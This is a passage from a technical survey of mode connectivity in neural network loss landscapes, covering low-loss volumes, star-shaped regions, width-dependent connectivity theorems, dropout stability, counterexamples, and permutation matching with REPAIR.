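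The toy landscape also connects its low-loss points too easily. All its wedges pass through the origin, and scaling a point scales its toy loss by the same factor, so a zero-loss path through the origin joins any two zero-loss points. The loss of a real classifier is high near the origin. When $n$ is close to $D$, the wedges also cross elsewhere, so the toy model has other connecting paths. But its low-loss points are always connected, whereas Yang and colleagues found that connection failed for networks that were too small or had trained on images with many randomly changed labels.

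### From paths to volumes

Benton and colleagues extended the idea of joining many networks by looking for filled low-loss volumes instead of single paths. They built these volumes from simplexes, which include line segments, triangles and tetrahedra. In one example, two separately trained VGG-16 networks, $w_0$ and $w_1$, are the tips of two tetrahedra that share a triangular face. The corners of that face are three additional networks trained during the search. A path can run straight from $w_0$ to any point on the face and then straight to $w_1$, so the shape contains infinitely many paths with one bend. It does not contain the straight line from $w_0$ to $w_1$, which crosses a barrier.

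The method trains the extra corners one at a time. To place a new corner, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} L(\phi_h) - \lambda \log V$$

where $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_H$ are networks drawn at random from the current shape, $V$ is its volume, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the volume gets. Benton and colleagues drew five networks per step. Without the second term, a corner could settle on top of an existing one and add nothing.

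They joined four VGG-16 networks through three shared corners on CIFAR-100, and seven through nine corners on CIFAR-10. The second shape consists of 12 simplexes. They sampled 25 networks from each shape, all of which labelled more than 98% of the training images correctly. To estimate the dimension of the low-loss region, they kept adding corners between two networks on CIFAR-10. When they added the eleventh, the volume fell to about $10^{-4}$, from a maximum of $10^5$. The new corner lay almost within the space spanned by the others, like the top of a tetrahedron pressed down into its base.

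This gives a lower bound of ten dimensions. The wedge model implies far more, close to the total number of weights, so the measurement is compatible with wedges but also with a region that has far fewer dimensions. The method can also build a low-loss volume from a single trained network. On CIFAR-10, this took only about 10 more epochs per corner, compared with 200 to train the network. Networks sampled from the resulting simplex can be combined into an ensemble.

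Benton and colleagues concluded that all the modes found by standard training are points in one connected volume. Theoretical results support this for sufficiently large networks. Huang and Deng cite a proof by Nguyen that, for such networks with piecewise-linear activations, the set of points below any loss threshold is connected and, like a wedge, unbounded. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved that if a network's perfect solutions are isolated points that differ only in the order of their neurons, adding one neuron to each layer is enough to join these points into a single manifold.

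*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) makes a similar conjecture for a small transformer that learns addition modulo 97. The loss stayed below 0.0015 along the path found between two separately trained copies, but one such path is weak evidence for a claim about the whole region.

### Stars and short detours

Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, asked whether low-loss paths between many pairs of minima can all bend at the same network. They call the low-loss region star-shaped if straight low-loss lines connect one point in it, the centre, to every minimum in a given set.

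The question has an exact answer in a small case. A "teacher" network adds up $M$ ReLU neurons, each applied to one coordinate of the input. A "student" network with $m$ neurons and fixed output weights must match the teacher's output on every input. The student's loss is zero exactly when each neuron's weight vector is either zero or a positive multiple of one of the $M$ axes, and the weights on each axis add up to 1. The straight line between two solutions has zero loss only if no neuron is on different axes in the two solutions.

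The table shows two solutions for $M = 2$ and $m = 4$, with a centre that joins them.

| Neuron | Solution A | Solution B | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, 0) | (½, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, ½) | (½, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (½, 0) | (0, ½) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, ½) | (0, ½) | (0, 1) |

Halfway between A and B, neurons 2 and 3 both have the weights (¼, ¼). For the input (1, −1), they output zero and the network returns ½ instead of 1. On the way to the centre, by contrast, the output of those two neurons shrinks to zero while neurons 1 and 4 replace their contribution, and the loss stays at zero.

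The solutions of this student network form a structure much like the one Fort and Jastrzebski proposed. Each assignment of neurons to axes gives one flat piece, and two pieces meet where the neurons they assign differently have zero weights. The proportions differ, though, because with 512 neurons and four inputs, each piece has 508 dimensions in a weight space of 2,048, so three-quarters of the directions are short. The pieces are also bounded, because the weights on each axis must add up to 1.

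A centre for many solutions requires a very wide network. In the construction above, each axis needs at least one neuron that is on that axis in every solution, and this becomes less likely with each solution added. Lin and colleagues proved that $k$ random solutions have a common centre with probability at least

$$1 - M\left(1 - \frac{1}{M^k}\right)^{m-kM}$$

For $M = 4$, the formula guarantees a centre with 99% probability for two solutions if the student has about 100 neurons, and for five solutions if it has about 6,150.

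In practice, Lin and colleagues found centres for much larger networks. In each setting, they trained five networks, then trained a centre to have low average loss on the straight lines from it to each of the five. The table gives the highest loss between two of the five networks, averaged over the ten pairs.

| Network | Dataset | Highest loss, straight line | Highest loss, through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
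| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.25 | 0.0011 |
| VGG-16 | MNIST | 16.91 | 0.00003 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 6.21 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 3.28 | 0.01 |

They also looked for short paths by penalizing the distance from the bend to each of the two networks. The resulting paths were only 1.001 to 1.051 times as long as the straight line between the networks. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.051, compared with 1.83 for the chain that Garipov and colleagues found without such a penalty.

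Lin and colleagues suggest that the landscape may be close to convex in a certain sense. However, the loss on the straight line between two networks can be high even when a low-loss path between them is only slightly longer. For VGG-16 on MNIST, the path is 1.001 times as long as the straight line, so it bends away from the line by only about 2% of the line's length, yet the loss on straight lines between such networks reaches almost 17.

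The wedge model predicts short detours. If two random points on different wedges have coordinates of similar size, the path through the crossing is about $1/\sqrt{1-s/D}$ times as long as the straight line, where $s = D-n$ is the number of short directions. This ratio is 1.41 in the four-dimensional example, where half the directions are short, and 1.01 with 300 short directions out of 15,000. Fort and Jastrzebski did not derive this prediction, so it is a fairer test of the model than the findings they designed it to fit. Short detours support the general idea that only a small share of directions matters, but not the exact shape of the pieces.

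### One centre for every network?

Lin and colleagues trained each centre on the same networks that it had to connect. In *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) made the bolder conjecture that in sufficiently wide networks, a single "star model" has a low-loss straight line to every solution that SGD can reach, once that solution's neurons have been reordered to match.

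They trained a star model on 50 networks, rematching the neurons at the start of every epoch, then measured the loss barriers between it and five networks not used in its training. The results below are for ResNet-18, with neurons matched in every comparison.

| Dataset | Training loss, ordinary network | Training loss, star model | Barrier between two ordinary networks | Barrier from star model to new network |
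|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 2.905 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet | 0.711 | 1.380 | 5.948 | 2.794 |

On CIFAR-10, the star model had almost no barrier to the 50 networks used to train it, but a larger barrier to new networks. The barrier to new networks shrank as the number of training networks grew, and was still shrinking at 50. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that the barriers are often well above zero and suggest that more training networks or better matching would lower them.

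Greater width also lowers the barriers between networks, which makes a star model less necessary. In a residual network eight times the normal width, the barrier was about 0.004 from the star model to a new network and 0.012 between two ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the star model's loss was almost twice that of an ordinary network, so by that standard it was not in the low-loss region.

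## Why do low-loss paths exist, and when do they fail?

Low-loss paths exist largely because trained networks have more neurons than they need. A neuron that the network can temporarily do without can change its role without affecting the loss. When the network needs every neuron, the same change raises the loss, and two equally good solutions may have no low-loss path between them.

### The three-neuron detour

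On every path from the two-neuron network that computes $f(x) = x$ to the copy with its two neurons swapped, the loss rises to at least ½ at some point. If the network also has a third hidden neuron, with input weight $u_3$ and output weight $v_3$ both zero, a path of seven straight segments reaches the swapped copy without that rise in loss.

| Move | Change | Input weights afterwards | Output weights afterwards |
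|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| 1 | Raise $u_3$ to 1 | (1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| 2 | Shift output weight from neuron 1 to neuron 3 | (1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| 3 | Lower $u_1$ to −1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| 4 | Shift output weight from neuron 2 to neuron 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 5 | Raise $u_2$ to 1 | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 6 | Shift output weight from neuron 3 to neuron 2 | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) |
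| 7 | Lower $u_3$ to 0 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

Moves 1, 3, 5 and 7 change the input weight of a neuron whose output weight is zero, so they don't affect the output. Moves 2, 4 and 6 shift output weight between two neurons with equal input weights. Partway through move 2, for example, the output weights of neurons 1 and 3 are $1-s$ and $s$, so together they contribute $(1-s)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the same as before the move. The network therefore computes $f(x) = x$ at every point on the path, for every input and not only the two training inputs. The path is about 10.2 long, compared with 4 for the straight line.

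Weight decay would put a small barrier on this path, because the sum of squared weights rises from 4 to 5. A smoother path avoids the barrier by shrinking both weights of neuron 1 to $\sqrt{1-s}$ while growing both weights of neuron 3 to $\sqrt{s}$. Their contributions still add up to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the sum of squares stays at 4. Neuron 1 ends with both weights at zero, so it can grow back with negative weights while neuron 2 shrinks. Neuron 2 can then replace neuron 3 in the same way.

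The jump from two neurons to three also occurs for other functions. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a one-dimensional input, the global minima of the squared error without weight decay form exactly two pieces at width 2 and a single piece from width 3 upward.

### XOR and the resilience argument

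Draxler and colleagues offered the same manoeuvre as a possible explanation for their flat paths. Their example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, with two hidden neurons, Alice and Bob. Any path that exchanges the two gets at least one of the four input combinations wrong on the way. Adding a third neuron, Charlie, makes a zero-loss path possible. Charlie computes what Bob did while Bob changes into a copy of Alice, and Alice then changes into what Bob was. They add that a second layer of two neurons would also allow a zero-loss path, so extra depth can supply the spare capacity as well.

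They also made a looser argument from resilience. If someone slightly changes one weight of a trained network, the many other weights can probably adapt to make up for it. Repeating this with different weights could move the network far from its starting point while keeping the loss low. Dropout and pruning give the idea some support, since networks often keep working after losing many neurons or connections.

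A resilient solution may still have no low-loss path to another particular solution. In the two-neuron network, rescaling can make up for a small change in any one weight, but no low-loss path connects the network to its swapped copy.

Having more weights than training examples does not guarantee a low-loss path either. The two-neuron network has four weights and two examples to fit. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) proves that the perfect solutions of a nearly identical network form two separate pieces.

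For the same reason, Huang and Deng's explanation of connected valleys is incomplete. They attribute the valleys to rescaling and permutation symmetries. The two-neuron network has both symmetries, but permutation only guarantees that a second solution exists. A low-loss path to it requires something more, such as a spare neuron.

### Theorems for very wide layers

Freeman and Bruna's theorem, in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. The loss is the squared error averaged over the whole data distribution, plus a penalty on the absolute size of the output weights, and there is a cap on the length of each neuron's input weight vector. Between any two solutions with loss at most $\lambda$, there is a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of $\lambda$ and a number $\epsilon$. For networks with $n$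 inputs,

$$\epsilon = O\big(m^{-1/n}\big)$$

The proof frees neurons by merging similar ones. If a layer has enough neurons, some of their input weight vectors point in almost the same direction. Those neurons respond almost identically, so one neuron's output weight can be transferred to another with only a small increase in loss. The freed neurons can form a small network that fits the data by itself, and paths from both solutions can meet at that network.

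The guarantee improves very slowly with width. For a network with $n$ inputs, halving $\epsilon$ takes $2^n$ times as many neurons, or 1,024 times as many for ten inputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the factor is $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits. This is only an upper bound, so real barriers may shrink much faster. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) links how the barrier shrinks with width to how well such networks can approximate functions.

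Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, removed $\epsilon$ for networks with more neurons than training examples. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth and any loss that is convex in the network's outputs, including cross-entropy. If the $N$ training examples are all different, the first hidden layer has at least $2N$ neurons, and the later layers get steadily narrower, then the low-loss region is connected at every loss threshold. This region includes all weight settings below the threshold, even those training could not reach.

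The activation function must be strictly increasing and take every real value. Leaky ReLU meets both conditions because it multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor instead of setting them to zero. For ordinary ReLU, Nguyen's proof requires at least $2N$ neurons in every hidden layer.

Two years later, Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, reduced the requirement for the first layer from $2N$ to $N+1$. The proof is a general version of the three-neuron detour:

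1. Write down each first-layer neuron's outputs on the training set as a list of $N$ numbers. Among $N+1$ such lists, at least one is a weighted sum of the others.
2. Adjust the other neurons' output weights to replace that neuron's contribution, and reduce its own output weights to zero. No output on the training set changes.
3. Use the silent neuron as the spare. It copies another neuron and takes over its output weights, and the other neuron is then free to move to the input weights it has in the target network.
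4. Repeat until the whole first layer matches the target network.
5. Connect the remaining layers. The first layer's outputs for the $N$ examples are now linearly independent, which lets the later layers move towards a common set of better outputs. Because the loss is convex in the outputs, it does not rise on the way.

The worked example fits this count, since it has two training inputs and needs three neurons. But step 2 preserves the outputs only on the training examples, so the theorem doesn't rule out a rise in test error along the path. Garipov and colleagues saw such a rise on their Wide ResNet chain.

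Weight decay can reduce the number of neurons in use. For regularised networks with one hidden layer, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that, under two of the penalties it studies, a path of optimal solutions leads from any optimal solution to one with at most $2P$ active neurons. $P$ is the number of patterns in which a neuron can be on or off across the training examples. A width of $4P$ is then enough to connect all the optimal solutions, because the network has room for the active neurons of any two of these reduced solutions at once.

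### Networks that can lose half their neurons

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, objected that such widths are unrealistic. They also noted that the 2018 experiments connected only solutions found by training, so a theorem need not cover every solution. They looked for a property of trained networks that would be enough to guarantee low-loss paths between them.

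The property they chose is dropout stability. A network with one hidden layer is $\epsilon$-dropout stable if some set of at least half its neurons can be silenced, and the rest rescaled by a common factor, without raising the loss by more than $\epsilon$. For every hidden layer in a deeper network, it must be possible to do this to that layer and all later hidden layers at once.

Any two $\epsilon$-dropout-stable ReLU networks A and B have a path between them on which the loss exceeds the higher of their two losses by at most $\epsilon$. With one hidden layer, the path works like this:

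1. Move A's output weights in a straight line to those of its halved version.
2. Give the silent half of A the input weights of B's surviving half.
3. Move the output weights in a straight line from A's half to B's half.
4. Put B's neurons in their proper places, using the silent half as spares.
5. Restore B's other half by running step 1 in reverse for B.

Steps 2 and 4 do not change the function. Whenever the other steps change it, they change only output weights. The loss is convex in the output weights, so along each straight line it never exceeds the larger of the losses at the two ends. If A and B have losses of 0.02 and 0.03 and halving adds at most 0.01, the loss on the path stays at or below 0.04.

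Deeper networks need paths with more segments, because the loss is not convex in the weights of earlier layers. For networks with three layers of weights, it takes six straight segments to get from each network to its halved version and at most eight to join the two halved versions, for a total of 20. A stronger assumption, noise stability, is that small random disturbances in one layer have little effect on later layers. Under this assumption, ten segments are enough at any depth, and the upper bound on the extra loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the narrowest layer's width, if the other stability measures stay the same.

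Dropout stability can be tested on ordinary networks, unlike a requirement of 50,001 neurons. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST without dropout, with 32 filters in each of three layers. Using the best of 20 random subnetworks at each size, they found the networks fairly stable. They also built a path between two VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10. The training loss stayed fairly low along this path, but on the straight line between the networks it reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%.

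However, they had trained those VGG-11 networks with dropout. Without it, the first few layers were less stable, so the theorem does not fully explain why ordinary networks are connected. *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (2021) eases this problem by training the smaller subnetworks instead of just deleting neurons. In its experiments, the resulting bound stayed close to the original network's loss at every layer, whereas just deleting neurons gave a large test error at the first layers.

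*Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Shevchenko and Mondelli, 2019) proves that training with a simplified form of SGD makes sufficiently wide networks dropout-stable. The network it studies averages the contributions of its hidden neurons. When there are many neurons and the learning rate is small, the trained neurons behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, so half of them give nearly the same average as all of them, just as half the respondents to a large poll give nearly the same result as the full group.

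For two trained networks with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, a path of seven straight pieces connects them, and the loss along it rises by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log m / m}$, plus a term that vanishes as the learning rate shrinks. Going from 100 neurons to 10,000 reduces the first term about sevenfold. The two networks may have different starting weights, training samples and training times.

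The theorem makes restrictive assumptions, though: SGD uses each example only once, the loss is the squared error on the whole data distribution, and in deep networks the first and last layers keep their random starting weights. The constant in the bound for one hidden layer also grows exponentially with the cube of the training time. The theorem supports the trend that barriers shrink with width, but it cannot predict their height in a particular network.

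### Solutions that no low-loss path connects

Extra width does not guarantee connectivity for every dataset. For any number of hidden neurons $h$, Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a dataset that two different ReLU networks fit perfectly. One network uses two of its neurons, one of which has a negative output weight, while the other uses all $h$, each with a positive output weight.

On any path from the $h$-neuron solution to the two-neuron one, some output weight must reach zero before any can become negative. At that point, at most $h-1$ neurons contribute, all with positive output weights, and no such network fits the data. The two-neuron solution's spare neurons do not prevent this, because the $h$-neuron solution has none. This lack of spare neurons is also why the $h$-neuron solution is not dropout stable.

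This does not contradict Nguyen's theorems, because the dataset depends on $h$ and contains more than three times as many examples as the network has hidden neurons. There is also no sign that SGD would end at the $h$-neuron solution, so the example limits what can be proved but does not predict what happens in training.

Nguyen also proved that $N$ neurons can be too few. A network with one hidden layer of $m \le N$ neurons can fit $m$ examples with linearly independent target vectors only if the $m \times m$ matrix of the neurons' outputs on those examples has a nonzero determinant. Swapping two neurons swaps two columns of this matrix, which reverses the determinant's sign. Any continuous path from the original network to the swapped one must therefore pass through a determinant of zero, where the network cannot fit the data.

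The bound of $N+1$ is thus the best possible without further assumptions. In practice, the counterexample covers only very narrow networks. Linearly independent targets require at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, so for a classifier with ten outputs, the counterexample does not apply to networks with more than ten hidden neurons.

Freeman and Bruna argued that any ReLU architecture can have disconnected solutions on some datasets. One way to construct such a dataset is to spread inputs over the whole input space and use a network of that architecture to generate the targets. Reproducing these targets exactly can require every neuron, which leaves none free for an exchange.

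### Counting the pieces in linear networks

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* gives the exact number of separate pieces that the zero-loss solutions form in certain linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. If the input, the output and every hidden layer have the same width, and the matrices of training inputs and targets are invertible, the solutions of an $l$-layer network form $2^{l-1}$ pieces.

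A zero-loss solution can have any invertible matrices in the first $l-1$ layers, and these determine the last one. Each of these $l-1$ matrices has a positive or negative determinant, and the sign cannot change along a path unless the determinant passes through zero, where the matrix is no longer invertible. The solutions therefore form $2^{l-1}$ separate pieces, one for each combination of signs. A network of 20 such layers has 524,288 pieces, whatever its width.

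The width makes no difference only because the input and output widen with the hidden layers. Freeman and Bruna proved that, for linear networks without a weight penalty, the low-loss region is connected at every threshold if the hidden layers are wider than the smaller of the input and the output. In the two-weight model, the solutions of $pq = 1$ form two separate branches, and adding a second hidden neuron connects them. The condition becomes $p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 = 1$, and setting $p_1 = q_1 = \cos t$ and $p_2 = q_2 = \sin t$ satisfies it for every $t$. As $t$ runs from 0 to $\pi$, the first neuron's weights go from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) without any rise in loss.

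Skip connections can also merge pieces. Take three layers with a single weight each and a training example with input and target 1. Without a skip connection, zero loss requires $w_3w_2w_1 = 1$. Any non-zero $w_1$ and $w_2$ will do, so the solutions form four pieces, one for each combination of signs. A skip connection around the first two layers changes the condition to

$$w_3\,(w_2w_1 + 1) = 1$$

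Now $w_1$ or $w_2$ can be zero, because the input still reaches the last layer. Only combinations with $w_2w_1 = -1$ are forbidden. They form a hyperbola whose two branches divide the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$ into three regions, so there are three pieces instead of four. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* suggests that this effect may help explain why ResNets and DenseNets work well, but the proof covers only this three-weight case, which has no nonlinear function.

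The same work also proves that, in networks where rescaling leaves the function unchanged, the straight line between two solutions in the same piece can have an arbitrarily high barrier. In the two-weight model, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) lie on the same branch of $pq = 1$, but the squared error at their midpoint is about 600.

### How much of the observed connectivity is proved?

The theorems ask for very different things when one applies them to CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images.

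| Result | Networks | Requirement on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Bruna | One hidden ReLU layer | $2^{3072}$ times the width to halve the bound |
| Nguyen (2019) | Fully connected, ReLU | 100,000 neurons in every hidden layer |
| Nguyen (2021) | Fully connected, Leaky ReLU, narrowing layers | 50,001 neurons in the first hidden layer |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | ReLU, including convolutional | No fixed width, but both networks must be dropout stable |
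| Shevchenko and Mondelli | One hidden layer, or deep with fixed first and last layers | Large but unspecified width, small learning rate |

A first layer of 50,001 neurons would have about 154 million weights on CIFAR images, roughly 150 times as many as the whole of DenseNet-40-12. The plain convolutional networks of Draxler and colleagues had 12 to 96 channels per layer. Each channel produces one output for each position in the image, and all of these outputs share the same weights. Nguyen's proof does not carry over to such networks because it requires moving neurons one at a time, which shared weights prevent. Nguyen acknowledged that the 2019 results do not apply directly to the networks in the 2018 experiments.

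In practice, connectivity also appears in networks much narrower than the theorems require. Anokhin and Yarotsky's networks with a single hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, a twenty-fifth of $N+1$, lost only 0.4 percentage points of test accuracy along a trained chain. The number of training examples is therefore a poor guide to the width that real data requires. The number of neurons a trained network can do without is probably a better guide. It is consistent with the results of Ballard and colleagues, who found barriers with three hidden neurons but not with more.

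None of these theorems proves that the low-loss region is connected for the ResNets and DenseNets of 2018, at their actual sizes and with batch normalisation and weight decay. The closest result shows that a low-loss path joins two trained networks if half the neurons can be removed from each with little increase in loss. The path it guarantees has many segments, whereas Garipov and colleagues found low-loss paths with only one bend. Lin and colleagues proved that one bend can be enough, but only for their simple teacher–student networks, and it remains unexplained why one bend is so often enough for real networks.

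## Does the barrier disappear when neurons are matched first?

In many experiments, reordering the neurons of one network to match those of the other removes most of the barrier on the straight line between them. When the networks are very wide, practically all of it disappears. For networks of ordinary width on harder datasets, part of the barrier remains. Matching replaces one network with a reordered copy that computes the same function, so the straight line runs to the copy instead of the original, whereas a search for a curved path keeps both networks as they are.

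### The conjecture and its first evidence

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutation symmetry causes the barriers between separately trained wide networks. If so, the neurons in each of most solutions that SGD finds could be reordered so that the straight line between any two of these networks crosses no barrier. The low-loss region would then contain essentially one basin, repeated for every ordering of the neurons. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the number of orderings for ResNet-50 at about $10^{55109}$ in *Git Re-Basin*.

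There are too many possible reorderings to try them all, so Entezari and colleagues tested the conjecture indirectly. Using more than 3,000 trained networks, they compared separately trained networks with randomly reordered copies of a single network, for which the conjecture is true by construction. Barriers in the two groups were very similar and changed in the same way with width, depth and dataset. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same results would appear if separately trained networks had barriers that no reordering could remove, because the cause of a barrier cannot be inferred from its height.

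Entezari and colleagues also searched for good orderings directly, by trying random reorderings and keeping those that lowered the barrier. This removed the barrier between some fully connected networks on MNIST, but it could not lower the barriers between VGGs or ResNets. MNIST is also an easy test, because the barrier between networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons was only 1.7 percentage points of training error before any reordering, compared with 49 points on CIFAR-10.

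Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons, $d$ inputs and random, untrained weights. With high probability, the hidden neurons of one network can be reordered so that the interpolated network's output is close to the interpolation of the two networks' outputs. The bound on the gap shrinks roughly as $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$. With ten inputs, halving the bound requires $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) times as many neurons. The theorem does not cover trained networks, which are the subject of the conjecture.

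### Matching as an assignment problem

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the random search with a much faster method, weight matching, which searches for the ordering of network B's neurons that brings its weights as close as possible to network A's. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so minimizing the distance between the two weight vectors is the same as maximizing their dot product.

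With one hidden layer, the score for matching a neuron in one network to a neuron in the other is the dot product of all their weights. Suppose each network has two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The table gives each hidden neuron's input weights in brackets, then its output weight.

| | B1: (0, 1), −1 | B2: (3, 1), 1 | B3: (1, 2), 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (3, 0), 1 | −1 | **10** | 4 |
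| A2: (2, 2), 1 | 1 | 9 | **7** |
| A3: (0, 1), −2 | **3** | −1 | 0 |

A1 and A2 both score highest with B2, but only one of them can be matched with it. The best complete matching, in bold, has a total score of 20, while matching A2 with B2 and A1 with B3 scores 16. Finding the best matching is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs, and standard algorithms solve it exactly and quickly. The matching reduces the squared distance between the networks from 27 to 3. For the input (1, 0), network A outputs 5 and network B outputs 4. The network halfway between them outputs 2.25 with the neurons in their original order and 4.5 after matching.

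In deeper networks, the score of a pair also depends on how the neighbouring layers are ordered. If $P_\ell$ is the reordering of B's layer $\ell$, and $W_\ell$ and $W_{\ell+1}$ hold the weights into and out of that layer, the table of scores is

$$W^A_\ell\, P_{\ell-1}\,(W^B_\ell)^\top + (W^A_{\ell+1})^\top P_{\ell+1}\, W^B_{\ell+1}$$

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. The algorithm visits the hidden layers in random order, solves the assignment problem for each while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. It may not find the best overall ordering. With two or more hidden layers, finding the best ordering is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

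Weight matching uses no training data and took 33 seconds for ResNet-50. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried activation matching, which pairs neurons by their outputs on training images, and it worked about as well. A third method, which trains the ordering of neurons to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks, did slightly better but needed far more computation.

### How the result depends on width

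All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained between ResNet-20s of normal width. It shrank as the networks got wider and eventually reached zero, the first such result for separately trained ResNets. The widest networks tested were 32 times the normal width and had about 1,000 times as many weights, because the number of weights in most layers grows with the square of the width.

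On ImageNet, weight matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet-50s of normal width by 67%, and the network halfway between them had an accuracy of 51%. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that wider networks would do better. But matching also failed for VGGs on MNIST and for some fully connected networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate, so width is not the only condition.

A good ordering of neurons can exist even when a matching method fails to find it. Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect networks from early in training. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) took the ordering that matched two finished VGG-16s on CIFAR-10 and applied it to the same networks at earlier stages. The barrier in error was between 3% and 8% at every stage, compared with about 70% between the finished networks without matching.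 Weight matching on the early networks themselves had failed until about epoch 80.

For some solutions, however, no reordering of the neurons removes the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks, each with two hidden layers of two neurons. Both correctly classify points by whether the first coordinate is negative and the second is positive. One network checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, and the other does the reverse. All four possible orderings of the neurons leave a barrier. Reordering happens within a layer, so it cannot move a feature to another layer. The example does not refute the conjecture, which covers only solutions that SGD is likely to find in wide networks.

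### Variance collapse

Some of the barrier that remains after matching has a simple statistical cause. If a first-layer neuron has the same variance in both networks and the correlation between its two versions is $\rho$, its variance at the midpoint is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{mid}} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}$$

Identical neurons would have $\rho = 1$ and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4, which reduces the variance by 30%. The formula is exact only in the first layer, but losses accumulate with depth. If each of ten layers lost 30%, less than 3% would remain. In matched VGGs and ResNet-50s, the measured variance in the final layers fell more than tenfold. In a 35-layer fully connected network it fell almost to zero, so the last layers gave nearly the same output for every image. Jordan and colleagues call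 this variance collapse.

Their correction, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each neuron of the interpolated network so that its mean and standard deviation are linear interpolations of those in the two original networks. In the first-layer example, this multiplies the neuron's standard deviation by $1/\sqrt{0.7} \approx 1.2$. For deeper layers, the method measures the statistics on about 5,000 training examples. The correction can then be built into the weights, leaving an ordinary network of the original size.

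The table shows test accuracy at the midpoint between two matched networks, before and after REPAIR.

| Network | Dataset | Matched only | Matched, with REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times normal width, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times normal width, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
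| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 have an accuracy of 95.5%, and the remaining barrier between them is about 1.5 points. On ImageNet, the barrier is 20.1 points for the normal ResNet-50 and 12.9 for the wider one. Jordan and colleagues report a 90% reduction for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, relative to a 16-point barrier from earlier work by Singh and Jaggi. Relative to Jordan and colleagues' own matched networks without REPAIR, the reduction is about 95%.

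The two wide ResNet-20s also explain why Singh and Jaggi could not get the barrier below 16 points with a strong matching method, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues reduced it to zero. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation in their CIFAR-10 networks. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs separately for each input, even at test time, which probably stops the loss of variance from building up. At normal width, it also made the networks slightly less accurate (92.4% against 93.6%).

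Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a network corrected by REPAIR is no longer on the straight line. But in networks with batch normalisation, much of the correction consists of recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$, as Garipov and colleagues did for their curves. Correcting only the outputs of the convolutional layers is equivalent to this recomputation, and on ResNet-50 it already gives 53.2%. The uncorrected barrier is therefore partly an artefact of outdated statistics.

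### Proofs for wide networks

Ferbach and colleagues, in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), prove that with high probability, two sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with SGD are linearly connected once their neurons are matched. Each neuron can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its weights. If the neurons of both networks behave like random draws from the same distribution, they form two clouds of points with the same overall shape. With enough neurons, almost every point has a close partner in the other cloud, and averaging the two changes little.

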